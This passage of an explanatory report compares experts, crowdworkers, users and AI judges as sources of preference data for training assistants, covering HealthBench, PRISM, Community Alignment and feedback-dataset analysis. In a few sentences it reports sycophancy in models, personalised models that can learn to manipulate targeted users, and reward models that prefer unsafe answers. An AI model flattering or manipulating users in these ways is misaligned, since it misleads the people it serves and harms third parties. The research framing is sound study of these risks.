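It is also weaker evidence of different standards than it seems, because two small groups can clash by luck. Suppose experts and crowdworkers have identical tastes, and on every comparison 80% of people in either group prefer answer A. The chances that both pairs are unanimous are then:

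same winner: 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.411

opposite winners: 2 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.051

When both pairs are unanimous, they would pick opposite winners in 0.051 / (0.411 + 0.051), or 11%, of comparisons. This rate is higher than the one Jha found, even though the groups in this example don't differ.

Judgements collected for the MT-Bench benchmark add to the doubt. The benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons, although neither group consisted of crowdworkers. A better test would compare individuals to see whether a crowdworker and an expert disagree more often than two crowdworkers or two experts do. MultiPref contains the labels needed for this test, but Jha doesn't report the result.

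### What a ranking averages away

Jha also ranked the six models twice, once by the experts' labels and once by the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical.

A model's rank depends on its average win rate, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose crowdworkers prefer model X's answer to model Y's in 550 of 1,000 comparisons. If experts reverse 92 of the 1,000 verdicts, 46 in each direction, X still wins 550.

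The reversals may still follow a pattern. Perhaps the experts switched to X on 46 medical questions because Y had made errors that crowdworkers missed, and to Y on 46 coding questions because X's programs didn't run. A reward model learns from each comparison separately, so the experts' labels would teach it to penalize medical errors and broken programs that the crowdworkers' labels would teach it to overlook. If the reversals were random, the reward model would learn little from them. The value of the experts' labels for training therefore depends on whether experts reverse verdicts for consistent reasons, which can't be determined by counting reversals. Jha expects reward models to inherit the difference between the groups but didn't train any.

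Luck partly explains why experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models identically. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and the gap between two models typically changed by about 2.6 points. Two neighbouring models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one of the six models would have moved. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance is 86%, and with twenty, far fewer than public leaderboards often list, it is over 99.9%.

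### Whom do AI judges agree with?

Developers often use AI models as judges and justify this by reporting how often the models agree with people. Jha had three open-weight models judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The table covers the comparisons where the model gave the same verdict in both orders.

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
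|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three models agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. Testing the first model against crowdworkers instead of experts would raise its reported agreement by seven points.

Nobody knows why the AI judges lean towards the crowd. Jha first attributed it to random noise in the labels. If that were right, the more consistent judges would lean further towards the crowd, but they leaned less, so Jha withdrew the explanation. The models may have picked up crowdworkers' tastes from their training data, but Jha couldn't test this without knowing what that data was. The lean is also fairly small. When Jha included the comparisons where the order had changed the verdict, it shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and for two of the three judges it was no longer clearly different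 from zero. Changing only one judge's answer format altered more than half of its verdicts.

AI judges can also agree more with experts than with crowdworkers. Chi and colleagues studied GPT-5.6's replies to distressed Reddit users and had two AI judges rate how far each reply endorsed the user's account of events. The judges' agreement with clinically trained raters was 0.63 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.40 and 0.34 for crowdworkers. These models were stronger than Jha's, but the difference in task may matter more, since Jha's judges chose the better answer while Chi's applied a written definition of each behaviour.

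### What do crowdworkers miss in emotional support?

The crowdworkers in Chi's study also had a version of those definitions, but they marked endorsement in only 60% of the replies where both trained raters had marked it. The trained raters, who came from a university counselling programme, independently coded 60 replies without knowing which role GPT-5.6 had played in each. About three crowdworkers judged each reply, and the researchers used their majority vote to decide whether each behaviour was present.

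| Type of behaviour | Crowdworkers' vote when both trained raters marked it present | Crowdworkers' vote when both marked it absent |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% present | 59% absent |
| Reframing (offering another view of events) | 67% present | 80% absent |
| Endorsing the user's view | 60% present | 86% absent |

Crowdworkers tended to see soothing where the trained raters saw none, and to miss endorsement that the trained raters saw. People who respond to a reply's general warmth would likely make both mistakes. The crowdworkers did notice the manner of the replies, since they identified the role GPT-5.6 was playing 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

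The size of the gap is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from 42% to 75%. The crowdworkers' average ratings of endorsement agreed with the trained raters' average about as well (0.41) as the two trained raters agreed with each other (0.40). Averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so this doesn't show that one crowdworker is as good as one counsellor. It does suggest that a developer could learn more by asking several crowdworkers to rate severity than by counting their yes-or-no votes.

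Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a similar gap in a broader study. Three communication experts, a larger number of crowdworkers and three AI models answered 21 questions about 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The questions came from three existing rating schemes and one the researchers introduced, which asks, for example, how far the supporter encouraged the other person to say more.

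The experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.60, but crowdworkers reached only 0.33. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but its detailed results support 0.33. Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

In one conversation, the supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something that happens to everybody. One crowdworker agreed with them. The other three thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. A little training may not close such gaps. The crowdworkers who rated one of the four sets of conversations had an hour of training first and were still less consistent than the experts.

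### When the person seeking support disagrees with the experts

Experts who agree with one another share a standard, but it may not be the right one for the question. One of Kumar's rating schemes measures how far a reply would make its recipient feel understood, accepted or cared for. The experts agreed well with one another on this scheme, averaging 0.60. The recipients themselves also gave ratings for six of its questions. The experts' median agreement with the recipients was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowdworkers.

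Crowdworkers came closer than experts to the recipients' own ratings of how a reply felt. Kumar and colleagues warn that this agreement may be partly illusory. People seeking support may rate a stranger's kindness generously out of politeness, and crowdworkers may be generous for similar reasons. Their measure of agreement is higher when two groups use the same part of the scale, so shared generosity would raise it. Checking whether crowdworkers and recipients ranked the replies in the same order would remove that effect.

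Even so, the result counts against treating experts' labels as the truth about support in general. A counsellor's training is relevant to judging whether a reply accepts an accusation without evidence, but it doesn't make the counsellor a better judge than the recipient of whether the recipient felt understood.

### Is the disagreement about expertise or about the instructions?

A group's training may matter less than how clearly the question defines what to look for. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), three doctoral students in political science, classified texts from 14 studies in their field and had 165 crowdworkers and 13 AI models classify the same texts under the same written rules. Texts that divided the students also tended to divide the crowdworkers and the models, which suggests that the texts or the rules were unclear.

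The students then rewrote the rules for one task, deciding whether a text concerned the domestic politics of an adversary, to define the category more exactly and explain how to treat mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Familiarity may explain some of the rise, because they had written the new rules themselves and were seeing the texts again. But most of the recent AI models also came to agree with the students more, which familiarity can't easily explain.

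Even with better rules, crowdworkers probably wouldn't be interchangeable with trained readers. Across the 14 tasks, the crowdworkers agreed with the students less than recent AI models did, although everyone had the same rules. Nakamura and colleagues suspected in advance that crowdworkers would pay less attention, and the study can't separate inattention from lack of training. When a developer's annotators seem to lack expertise, the problem may partly be unclear instructions or careless reading, which are cheaper to fix.

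### How do physicians' criteria become a score?

Experts can also write rubrics, like the one for the quarrel. OpenAI used physicians' rubrics for HealthBench, a test of how well models handle conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar test for Chinese medicine models, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The score for an answer is

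points for the criteria it met / total of the positive points available

Suppose someone taking the blood thinner warfarin asks whether they can use ibuprofen for a sore back. The criteria and answers in this table are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Cautious answer | Reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers | +5 | Met | Met |
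| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Says that a few days of ibuprofen will be fine | −7 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | 13/16 = 81% | 1/16 = 6% |

The user might well prefer the reassuring answer because it shows interest in their back and lets them take the pill they have at home, and a crowdworker without medical knowledge might too. But a crowdworker or an AI model could tell the answers apart using criteria that a physician has written.

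In practice, an AI model does most of the marking. OpenAI's original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, which was not especially well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each case was one answer judged against one criterion, usually by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Their chance-corrected agreement was therefore roughly 0.36, lower than the 0.40 between Chi's two trained raters on endorsement.

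One might expect physicians to disagree most where medicine itself is uncertain. They didn't. The rates of disagreement were:

- 13.2% when the conversation involved no uncertainty
- 13.4% when the medical evidence was truly ambiguous
- 28.0% when the conversation lacked information or was unclearly worded

Physicians can presumably agree that the evidence is mixed and that an answer should make this clear. But if a conversation doesn't give the patient's age, each physician may imagine a different patient and so judge the answer differently. Users know such details, so some disagreement among experts comes from leaving users out of the judging.

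Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Missing information and the other categories together account for only about 3% of its variation. Differences in how strict physicians were explain just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how often physicians would contradict their own verdicts.

### Models that outscore the physicians

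Disagreement among the judges limits what a test can measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports HealthBench scores of 58.3 out of 100 for GPT-6 Astra and 57.0 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes the best models are approaching the test's noise ceiling, the point at which inconsistent marking hides real improvements. It now recommends HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own requests, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

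Long answers have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI corrects the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers average 3,185 characters, which reduces its score from 68.2 to

68.2 − 1.47 × (1,185 / 500) = 64.7

The other models' scores below come from OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI ran the tests of the Claude models itself. The physicians' score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (April 2026).

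| Who wrote the answers | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

The physicians had unlimited time and could use the web. The test measures how much of the content other physicians wanted appears in a written answer, and a doctor writing to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows. The physicians' low score therefore doesn't mean they would give patients worse care.

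Training a model to imitate the physicians' answers would give it a target score of 43.7, which every model in the table already exceeds. Physicians can still write criteria that reveal faults in all of these models, because people can recognise a better answer than they would write themselves. For models this capable, physicians' time is probably better spent writing criteria or corrections than writing example answers.

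### How far does an expert's authority reach?

The warfarin example is about the strongest argument for using experts. The user wants pain relief without harm, and the physician knows about a bleeding risk that the user doesn't. If the user learned of that risk, they would almost certainly change their mind about which answer was better. The physician's label therefore represents the judgement the user would make with more knowledge.

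Users can't mark an answer down for a danger they don't know about, and collecting more of their ratings doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Claude's users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that might have left them with false beliefs.

A professional norm can play the same role as a fact. A counsellor who hears about the quarrel with a friend knows that clients usually give one side of a story, and that agreeing too quickly can make them more certain of it. Many users would accept this reason if they heard it. But norms deserve more scrutiny than facts, because a profession may have adopted them to protect itself. An expert loses nothing by telling someone to see a doctor, though the user may lose a day's pay by going. Norms also vary from place to place. *ClinConsensus* points out that HealthBench contains no guidelines specific to China, so an answer that follows normal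 practice there may lose points under its criteria.

Expertise carries less weight when the user could know everything the expert knows and still reasonably disagree. A recruiter can say that employers rarely read a second page, but has no special standing to overrule a user who wants a cover letter that sounds like them, even if it somewhat lowers their chances. A counsellor can point out that an answer ignored a friend's side, but the user decides whether the friendship is worth saving. When experts choose between whole answers, each label mixes judgements that rely on their expertise with judgements that are up to the user, and the two can't be separated afterwards.

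Experts may also struggle to pass on what they know. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small Llama model score business proposals as nine individual experts had. The experts, who came from language-technology research and the IT industry, had rated each proposal on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers used model editing, which changes selected parts of a model to insert particular knowledge. They gave the model a few examples and a description of the expert's background, and in some versions also the expert's own account of how they assign scores.

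Adding these accounts made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points, and more accurate for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' judgement is tacit, meaning they use it but cannot state it. Alternatively, the experts may have been rationalising, since they wrote their accounts after scoring. The editing method, which was built for inserting facts, may also have been unsuitable, and a larger model might make better use of the same accounts.

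The experts' standards weren't very stable either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though the rest moved by just one point. The reported shares are all exact eighths, so the sample may have been tiny.

HealthBench's criteria seem to work better than these self-descriptions, possibly because they are more specific. A physician who writes "warns about bleeding" has one patient and one danger in mind, while a general description of what makes an idea innovative has to cover every proposal. Even at its best, the Llama model came closest to the experts' innovativeness scores only 7% of the time, compared with 45% for technical validity, which depends more on what the proposal contains.

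The model matched experts' scores more often when it learned from examples they had scored than when it was given descriptions of how they thought. With no information about the expert, it matched their scores 16% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on a small number of proposals that the expert had scored raised this to 33%. This gives developers who want a model to learn from counsellors a reason to collect their verdicts on many individual replies and rely less on their general descriptions of good support.

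## Whose values does each source carry into the model?

Counsellors judge answers by their profession's idea of good support, while users and crowdworkers have their own ideas. A developer who chooses a source of judgements therefore also chooses whose idea of a good answer to train the model on.

### Who decides what a good answer is?

Training on user data assumes that what people choose is what they want. The best argument for this assumption is that the person asking has to live with the answer. Someone asking for advice about a friend, for example, knows whether they want to keep the friendship, what they have already tried, and how much criticism they can take right now. A developer who overrules them needs some authority, and it isn't obvious what would give a software company that authority.

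Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, point out that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests and with other people's. The second conflict is harder to fix. More information might bring a user's ratings closer to their own interests, but the other people a response affects don't get to rate it, such as a friend the user is quarrelling with or a pensioner who would receive a scam email the assistant helped to write. A justified refusal frustrates the user who rates it and protects someone who doesn't, so user ratings undercount its value no matter how many users there are.

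In paid annotation, the people who write the guidelines are the authority. They can consider people who aren't in the conversation, write down how to settle a trade-off, and publish the result so that others can object. A rule against condemning someone who isn't there to reply would give the friend some protection. But nobody elected these writers, and a few employees of one company may end up settling questions that deeply divide the public, for users in countries they have never visited.

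In expert data, a profession's norms are the standard. These norms draw on many cases, including ones that went badly, and some protect third parties. For example, doctors in many countries must report certain infectious diseases whether or not the patient agrees. However, professions developed them for a relationship the assistant doesn't have with the user. A counsellor can hold back an opinion on a client's quarrel because there will be another session next week, and a physician can say "come and see me". The same caution from an assistant may leave the user without help.

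### What happens when the guidelines run out?

Guidelines never cover everything, so annotators have to use their own judgment. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares this to the discretion of judges, who must decide cases where legal principles conflict or don't apply. In one example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. An assistant could try to be accurate, refer the user to an expert, or reduce their anxiety, and the best answer depends on which goal takes priority.

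The researchers took 21 principles from a project that gathered rules for chatbots from the public. They had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker dataset, against each principle separately. In most pairs, either all the principles that applied pointed to the same answer or no principle applied. When the principles that applied all pointed to the same answer, the crowdworkers had chosen the other one 28.9% of the time.

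Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The crowdworkers had never seen these principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o may also have misread some answers. Still, the figure does show that the values in HH-RLHF come largely from the intuitions of the people Anthropic happened to hire, and not simply from a rulebook.

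Those intuitions don't necessarily reach the finished model either. The researchers ranked the principles by how often each one won when two conflicted. Two reward models trained on HH-RLHF ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the crowdworkers. The two language models trained with those reward models differed on 71% and 44% of the pairs, no better than before training. But the researchers measured this by asking the language models to pick the better answer, and one of them chose against the principles two-thirds of the time even when the principles were unanimous. That model may have been bad at the task, so its result is weak evidence about the values in its own replies.

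### Paying for a wider range of people

One response to the problem of unelected authors is to drop the guidelines and ask a much wider range of people. Kirk and colleagues did this in late 2023 for their dataset, PRISM. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, paid them £9 an hour, and didn't tell them what a good answer was. Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something that divided their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale.

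In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether an assistant should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and widely spread answers. So people disagree about how much values should matter as well as about the values themselves.

PRISM includes samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The full sample, though, leans towards white, Western and educated people and leaves out everyone who doesn't speak English.

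Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta, covers fewer countries in more depth. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The median annotator took part in 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn one person's tastes. At least ten people judged the same set of answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also see how much people disagree.

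Both projects paid people to talk about their values, so the conversations may differ from those they would have had anyway. But unlike a log of anonymous users, these datasets let a developer check whose preferences are included and whose are missing.

### Preferences that the answers can't reveal

Collecting labels from more people doesn't reveal their disagreements if the candidate answers don't differ on the points they disagree about. When a user writes that they are struggling with the death of someone close, some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both candidate answers are secular, the labels can't show who would have preferred a religious reply.

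The mathematics of a reward model leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an answer's score is its general quality plus w times its religious content, where w is how much the annotator values such content. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores:

gap = (quality of A − quality of B) + w × (religious content of A − religious content of B)

If A and B have equal religious content, the last term is zero for any w. Someone who loves religious content and someone who hates it would then give the same labels, so no amount of this data can reveal w.

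This happens often with real models. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, and the researchers had selected some of the answers to express opposite values. The researchers used two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study: traditional and religious versus secular values, and economic and physical security ("survival") versus individual self-expression.

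People's choices were spread widely over both dimensions in every country. The 21 language models almost always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences. The 41% figure may overstate the gap somewhat, because the main analysis left out every case where a participant chose the standard answer from Llama, one of the 21 models. Still, the result suggests that sampling from many models, as PRISM did, adds less variety of values than one might expect.

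Candidate answers are usually sampled independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled this way included a traditional one, and 30% included one that emphasised survival. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. In 1,000 comparisons, the number that could show whether people prefer traditional answers would therefore rise from about 150 to 600.

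They also tested whether more diverse candidate answers made values easier to learn. They kept PRISM's prompts but varied the candidate answers, and had an AI judge always pick the answer closest to a given value, such as traditional values. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled answers barely moved towards that value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on diverse answers from a single model beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, they are evidence of what training can pick up but don't show what people want.

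Community Alignment uses diverse answers. For the opening message, annotators chose among four answers, three that a model had written together and one standard Llama answer.

### How can values be read from the labels?

Once a dataset exists, a developer can try to work out what its labels reward. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Movva, Milli and colleagues do this without deciding in advance what to look for. They leave out questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics problems, and then take these steps:

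1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and subtracting answer B's list from answer A's gives a list that represents how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. Because it can use so few at a time, each feature tends to stand for one recognisable difference.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values.
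4. A regression estimates how each feature is related to people's choices.

The regression has the form

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

where σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers include length so that the known taste for longer answers doesn't distort the other effects. They then convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret. If a feature has an effect of −14 points, an answer that has it might win 43% of the time instead of 57%.

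The features capture much of the information in the labels. They predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a full reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

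The datasets turned out to reward very different things:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Avoids sexual role-play or descriptions | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
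| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Arena voters disfavored refusals, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers disfavored answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. When Movva and colleagues read the Arena examples where the refusal feature was strongest, they found models correctly refusing toxic requests while the other answer often complied. This doesn't show that Arena voters have worse values than crowdworkers, because each group might well have made the opposite choice in the other's role. A voter who typed a toxic request may have wanted the result, or at least to see whether the model would give in, whereas a crowdworker paid to provoke harmful answers had no use for them.

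Mixing the two datasets gives the reward model contradictory evidence about refusals, and how the model scores them may depend on little more than which dataset is larger.

### Changing a thousand labels

Because the method links each feature to particular examples, a developer can change the labels that cause problems. Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the winner and the loser. They then trained a small Llama reward model on the data and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

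With the original labels, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 swaps it got 46.2% right, a gain of 37 percentage points, which the paper reports as 37%. Accuracy in other areas, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't clearly change. The swaps took little effort, but the new reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

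Relabelling also changes whose values the data represents, because the researchers replaced the voters' choices with their own. That is easy to defend when the request was for help with a crime, since the potential victim had no vote. It would be harder for the sexual role-play that Arena voters also favoured, because it may affect nobody outside the conversation and the objection comes mainly from the developer.

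The researchers warn that their results are correlations, so the effect of −34 points for sustainability doesn't establish that Community Alignment's annotators are hostile to environmentalism. Of these annotators, 75% describe themselves as politically centre or left, and after reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what people had asked. Someone who wants a cheap weekend away, for example, may reject an eco-lodge without having anything against the environment. A reward model can still learn the pattern, though, and might then mark down sustainability in answers to people who had asked about it.

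### Are the differences between people or between answers?

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) helps to show how much of the difference between datasets comes from the answers people were given to choose between. It uses a fixed list of 40 traits instead of discovering features. For each pair of answers, the researchers use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which answer has more of each trait, or to record that the trait doesn't distinguish them. They then compare these labels with people's choices in MultiPref, Arena and PRISM.

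Their main measure, called strength, combines two quantities:

strength = (2 × share of times people chose the answer with more of the trait − 1) × share of pairs that differ on the trait

The table shows the two separately. "Differ" is the share of pairs in which Gemini detected a difference. "Chosen", calculated from the paper's agreement scores, is how often people preferred the answer with more of the trait.

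| Trait | MultiPref: differ | MultiPref: chosen | Arena: differ | Arena: chosen | PRISM: differ | PRISM: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 47% | 75% | 71% | 62% | 20% | 73% |
| Politeness | 34% | 71% | 42% | 51% | 58% | 63% |
| Concision | 66% | 28% | 47% | 40% | 79% | 36% |
| Ethical considerations | 27% | 66% | 19% | 49% | 48% | 64% |

When one answer had more formatting than the other, PRISM's participants chose it 73% of the time and Arena's voters 62%. Formatting still has a lower overall strength in PRISM (0.09, compared with 0.17 in Arena) because few of PRISM's pairs differ on it. PRISM told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for headings and lists.

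Arena's answers differed fairly often in politeness and in ethical considerations, but voters chose the answer with more of either trait only about half the time. So a lack of variety can't explain why these traits had no effect in Arena. The topics might, because someone asking for help with a spreadsheet has little use for ethical reflection, while someone asking about abortion may welcome it.

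The percentages are rough. Gemini labeled 47% of Arena's pairs as differing in concision but 96% as differing in verbosity, although the two traits are nearly opposites. Findeis and colleagues also warn that all their results depend on the mix of prompts and answers, and that the same annotators might reward other traits in another setting.

In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers judged identical pairs of answers to the same prompts, which isolates the effect of the people judging. Both groups favoured longer answers, with a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts and 0.37 for crowdworkers. The strength was 0.16 in Arena, where the people, prompts and answers were all different. Expertise therefore made a real but fairly small difference, smaller than the difference between datasets. PRISM suggests that personal background matters too. Kirk and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts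 from quite different people, such as "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven non-religious participants, and preferences still differed within these groups.

PRISM can also show the effect of prompts, because the same people took part in all three kinds of conversation. The small open model Zephyr-7B ranked highly in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. A company could therefore change which model appears best by changing the kinds of conversation it collects, even with the same participants.

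The candidate answers affect what a dataset can reveal about people's values, as a comparison of PRISM and Community Alignment shows. Both used the same wording to ask people to start conversations about their values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers mostly differed in tone and in whether the model engaged with the subject, while Community Alignment's differed in content, for example in whether they recommended luxury or budget options. PRISM could therefore show that people dislike evasive answers, but it could reveal little about which views they would like to hear.

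None of these comparisons fully explains the gap between Arena and HH-RLHF on refusals. The obvious experiment is to have crowdworkers judge Arena's pairs and Arena voters judge HH-RLHF's pairs. If the new judges mostly reached the same verdicts as the original ones, that would suggest the values depend mostly on the situation. If each group instead carried its own pattern of verdicts over to the other's pairs, a developer would have much more reason to worry about whom it asks.

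### How should conflicting preferences be added up?

Even in a perfect sample, people want different things, and the developer usually has only one model to train. To simulate how much the choice of judges matters, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from PRISM's US sample, picked the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how everyone else rated that model. Smaller groups picked worse models more often. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else.

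Groups of 100 white participants tended to pick models that suited the US sample slightly better on average than the models picked by representative groups of 100, but that suited non-white participants less well. No model suited everyone, and participants chose even the most popular one only 45% of the time when they could compare it with up to three others.

An invented example shows how the method of adding up can decide the outcome. A hundred people use an assistant, and each of them might one day ask for comfort after a death. They fall into three groups, which rate three possible replies out of 10:

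| Group | People | Messages per person each week | Secular reply | Religious reply | Reply that asks what would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 35 | 20 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 25 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose first that the candidates are the secular and religious replies, and that the developer keeps only the majority label. Groups A and C prefer the secular reply, so it wins 65 to 35. The data then omit Group B's view, even though its members dislike the secular reply the most.

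A developer that trains on user logs may count messages instead of people. The 35 users in Group B send 700 of the 1,000 messages each week, so if ratings are proportional to messages, the religious reply wins by 70% to 30%, even though the other 65 users prefer the alternative. A minority could easily outweigh the majority this way in logs where a few accounts produce much of the traffic. The developer could avoid this by giving each person the same total weight, but only if it can tell users apart.

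If the third reply is also a candidate, people prefer it to the secular reply by 60 to 40 and to the religious one by 65 to 35. The last method, personalisation, gives each group its favourite reply.

| Method | Reply | Average rating per person | Lowest group rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of people, two candidates | Secular | 5.9 | 3 (group B) |
| Weighted by messages | Religious | 5.0 | 2 (group A) |
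| Majority of people, three candidates | Asks what would help | 6.6 | 5 (group B) |
| Personalisation | Each group's favourite | 8.8 | 8 (group C) |

Adding a better candidate helped more here than any change in how to count votes between the first two. Averaging also treats everyone's 7 as the same, though people may mean different things by it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in PRISM's sliding scale. Majority votes avoid the problem but don't measure how strongly people feel.

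Personalisation is probably the best approach for some preferences. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that annotators differed most over whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and a single model trained on everyone's labels would tend to give them lists anyway. When the researchers adjusted only this preference for each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, predictions of the person's other choices improved by at most about one percentage point.

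They deliberately left political and moral preferences alone, because an assistant that adapts to those could entrench people's existing opinions. Each feature in their method has a name, so a developer can choose which ones to adapt. A model that learns whatever each user rewards doesn't offer that control, and the simulations showed that such a model can learn to manipulate targeted users.

Personalisation also does nothing for people outside the conversation. In the quarrel, suppose the flattering answer raises the user's rating from 7 to 9 but leaves the friend 5 points worse off on the same scale. Every method in the table would record a gain of 2. Personalisation would make the largest error, because a personalised model would learn which users most enjoy hearing that their friends are at fault and tell them so every time.

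## How can the sources be combined?

A developer can draw on different people for different parts of training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgements: extension, evidence and authority. Annotators extend the developer's own standard when they apply it to more answers than the developer could read. They provide evidence when they know something the developer doesn't, as a physician does about the risk of bleeding from taking ibuprofen with warfarin. They have authority when the choice is rightly theirs. A user can offer little evidence about that risk, but has authority over the tone of their own cover letter.

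### Choosing the prompts

User logs are the best source of prompts, because annotators tend to invent shorter and more uniform requests than users send. OpenAI combined users' prompts with paid annotators' judgements for InstructGPT, and Nvidia did the same for HelpSteer3.

Google does something similar with current conversations. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, human reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones to help improve Google's models. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects privacy, but reviewers probably know less about what the user wanted as a result.

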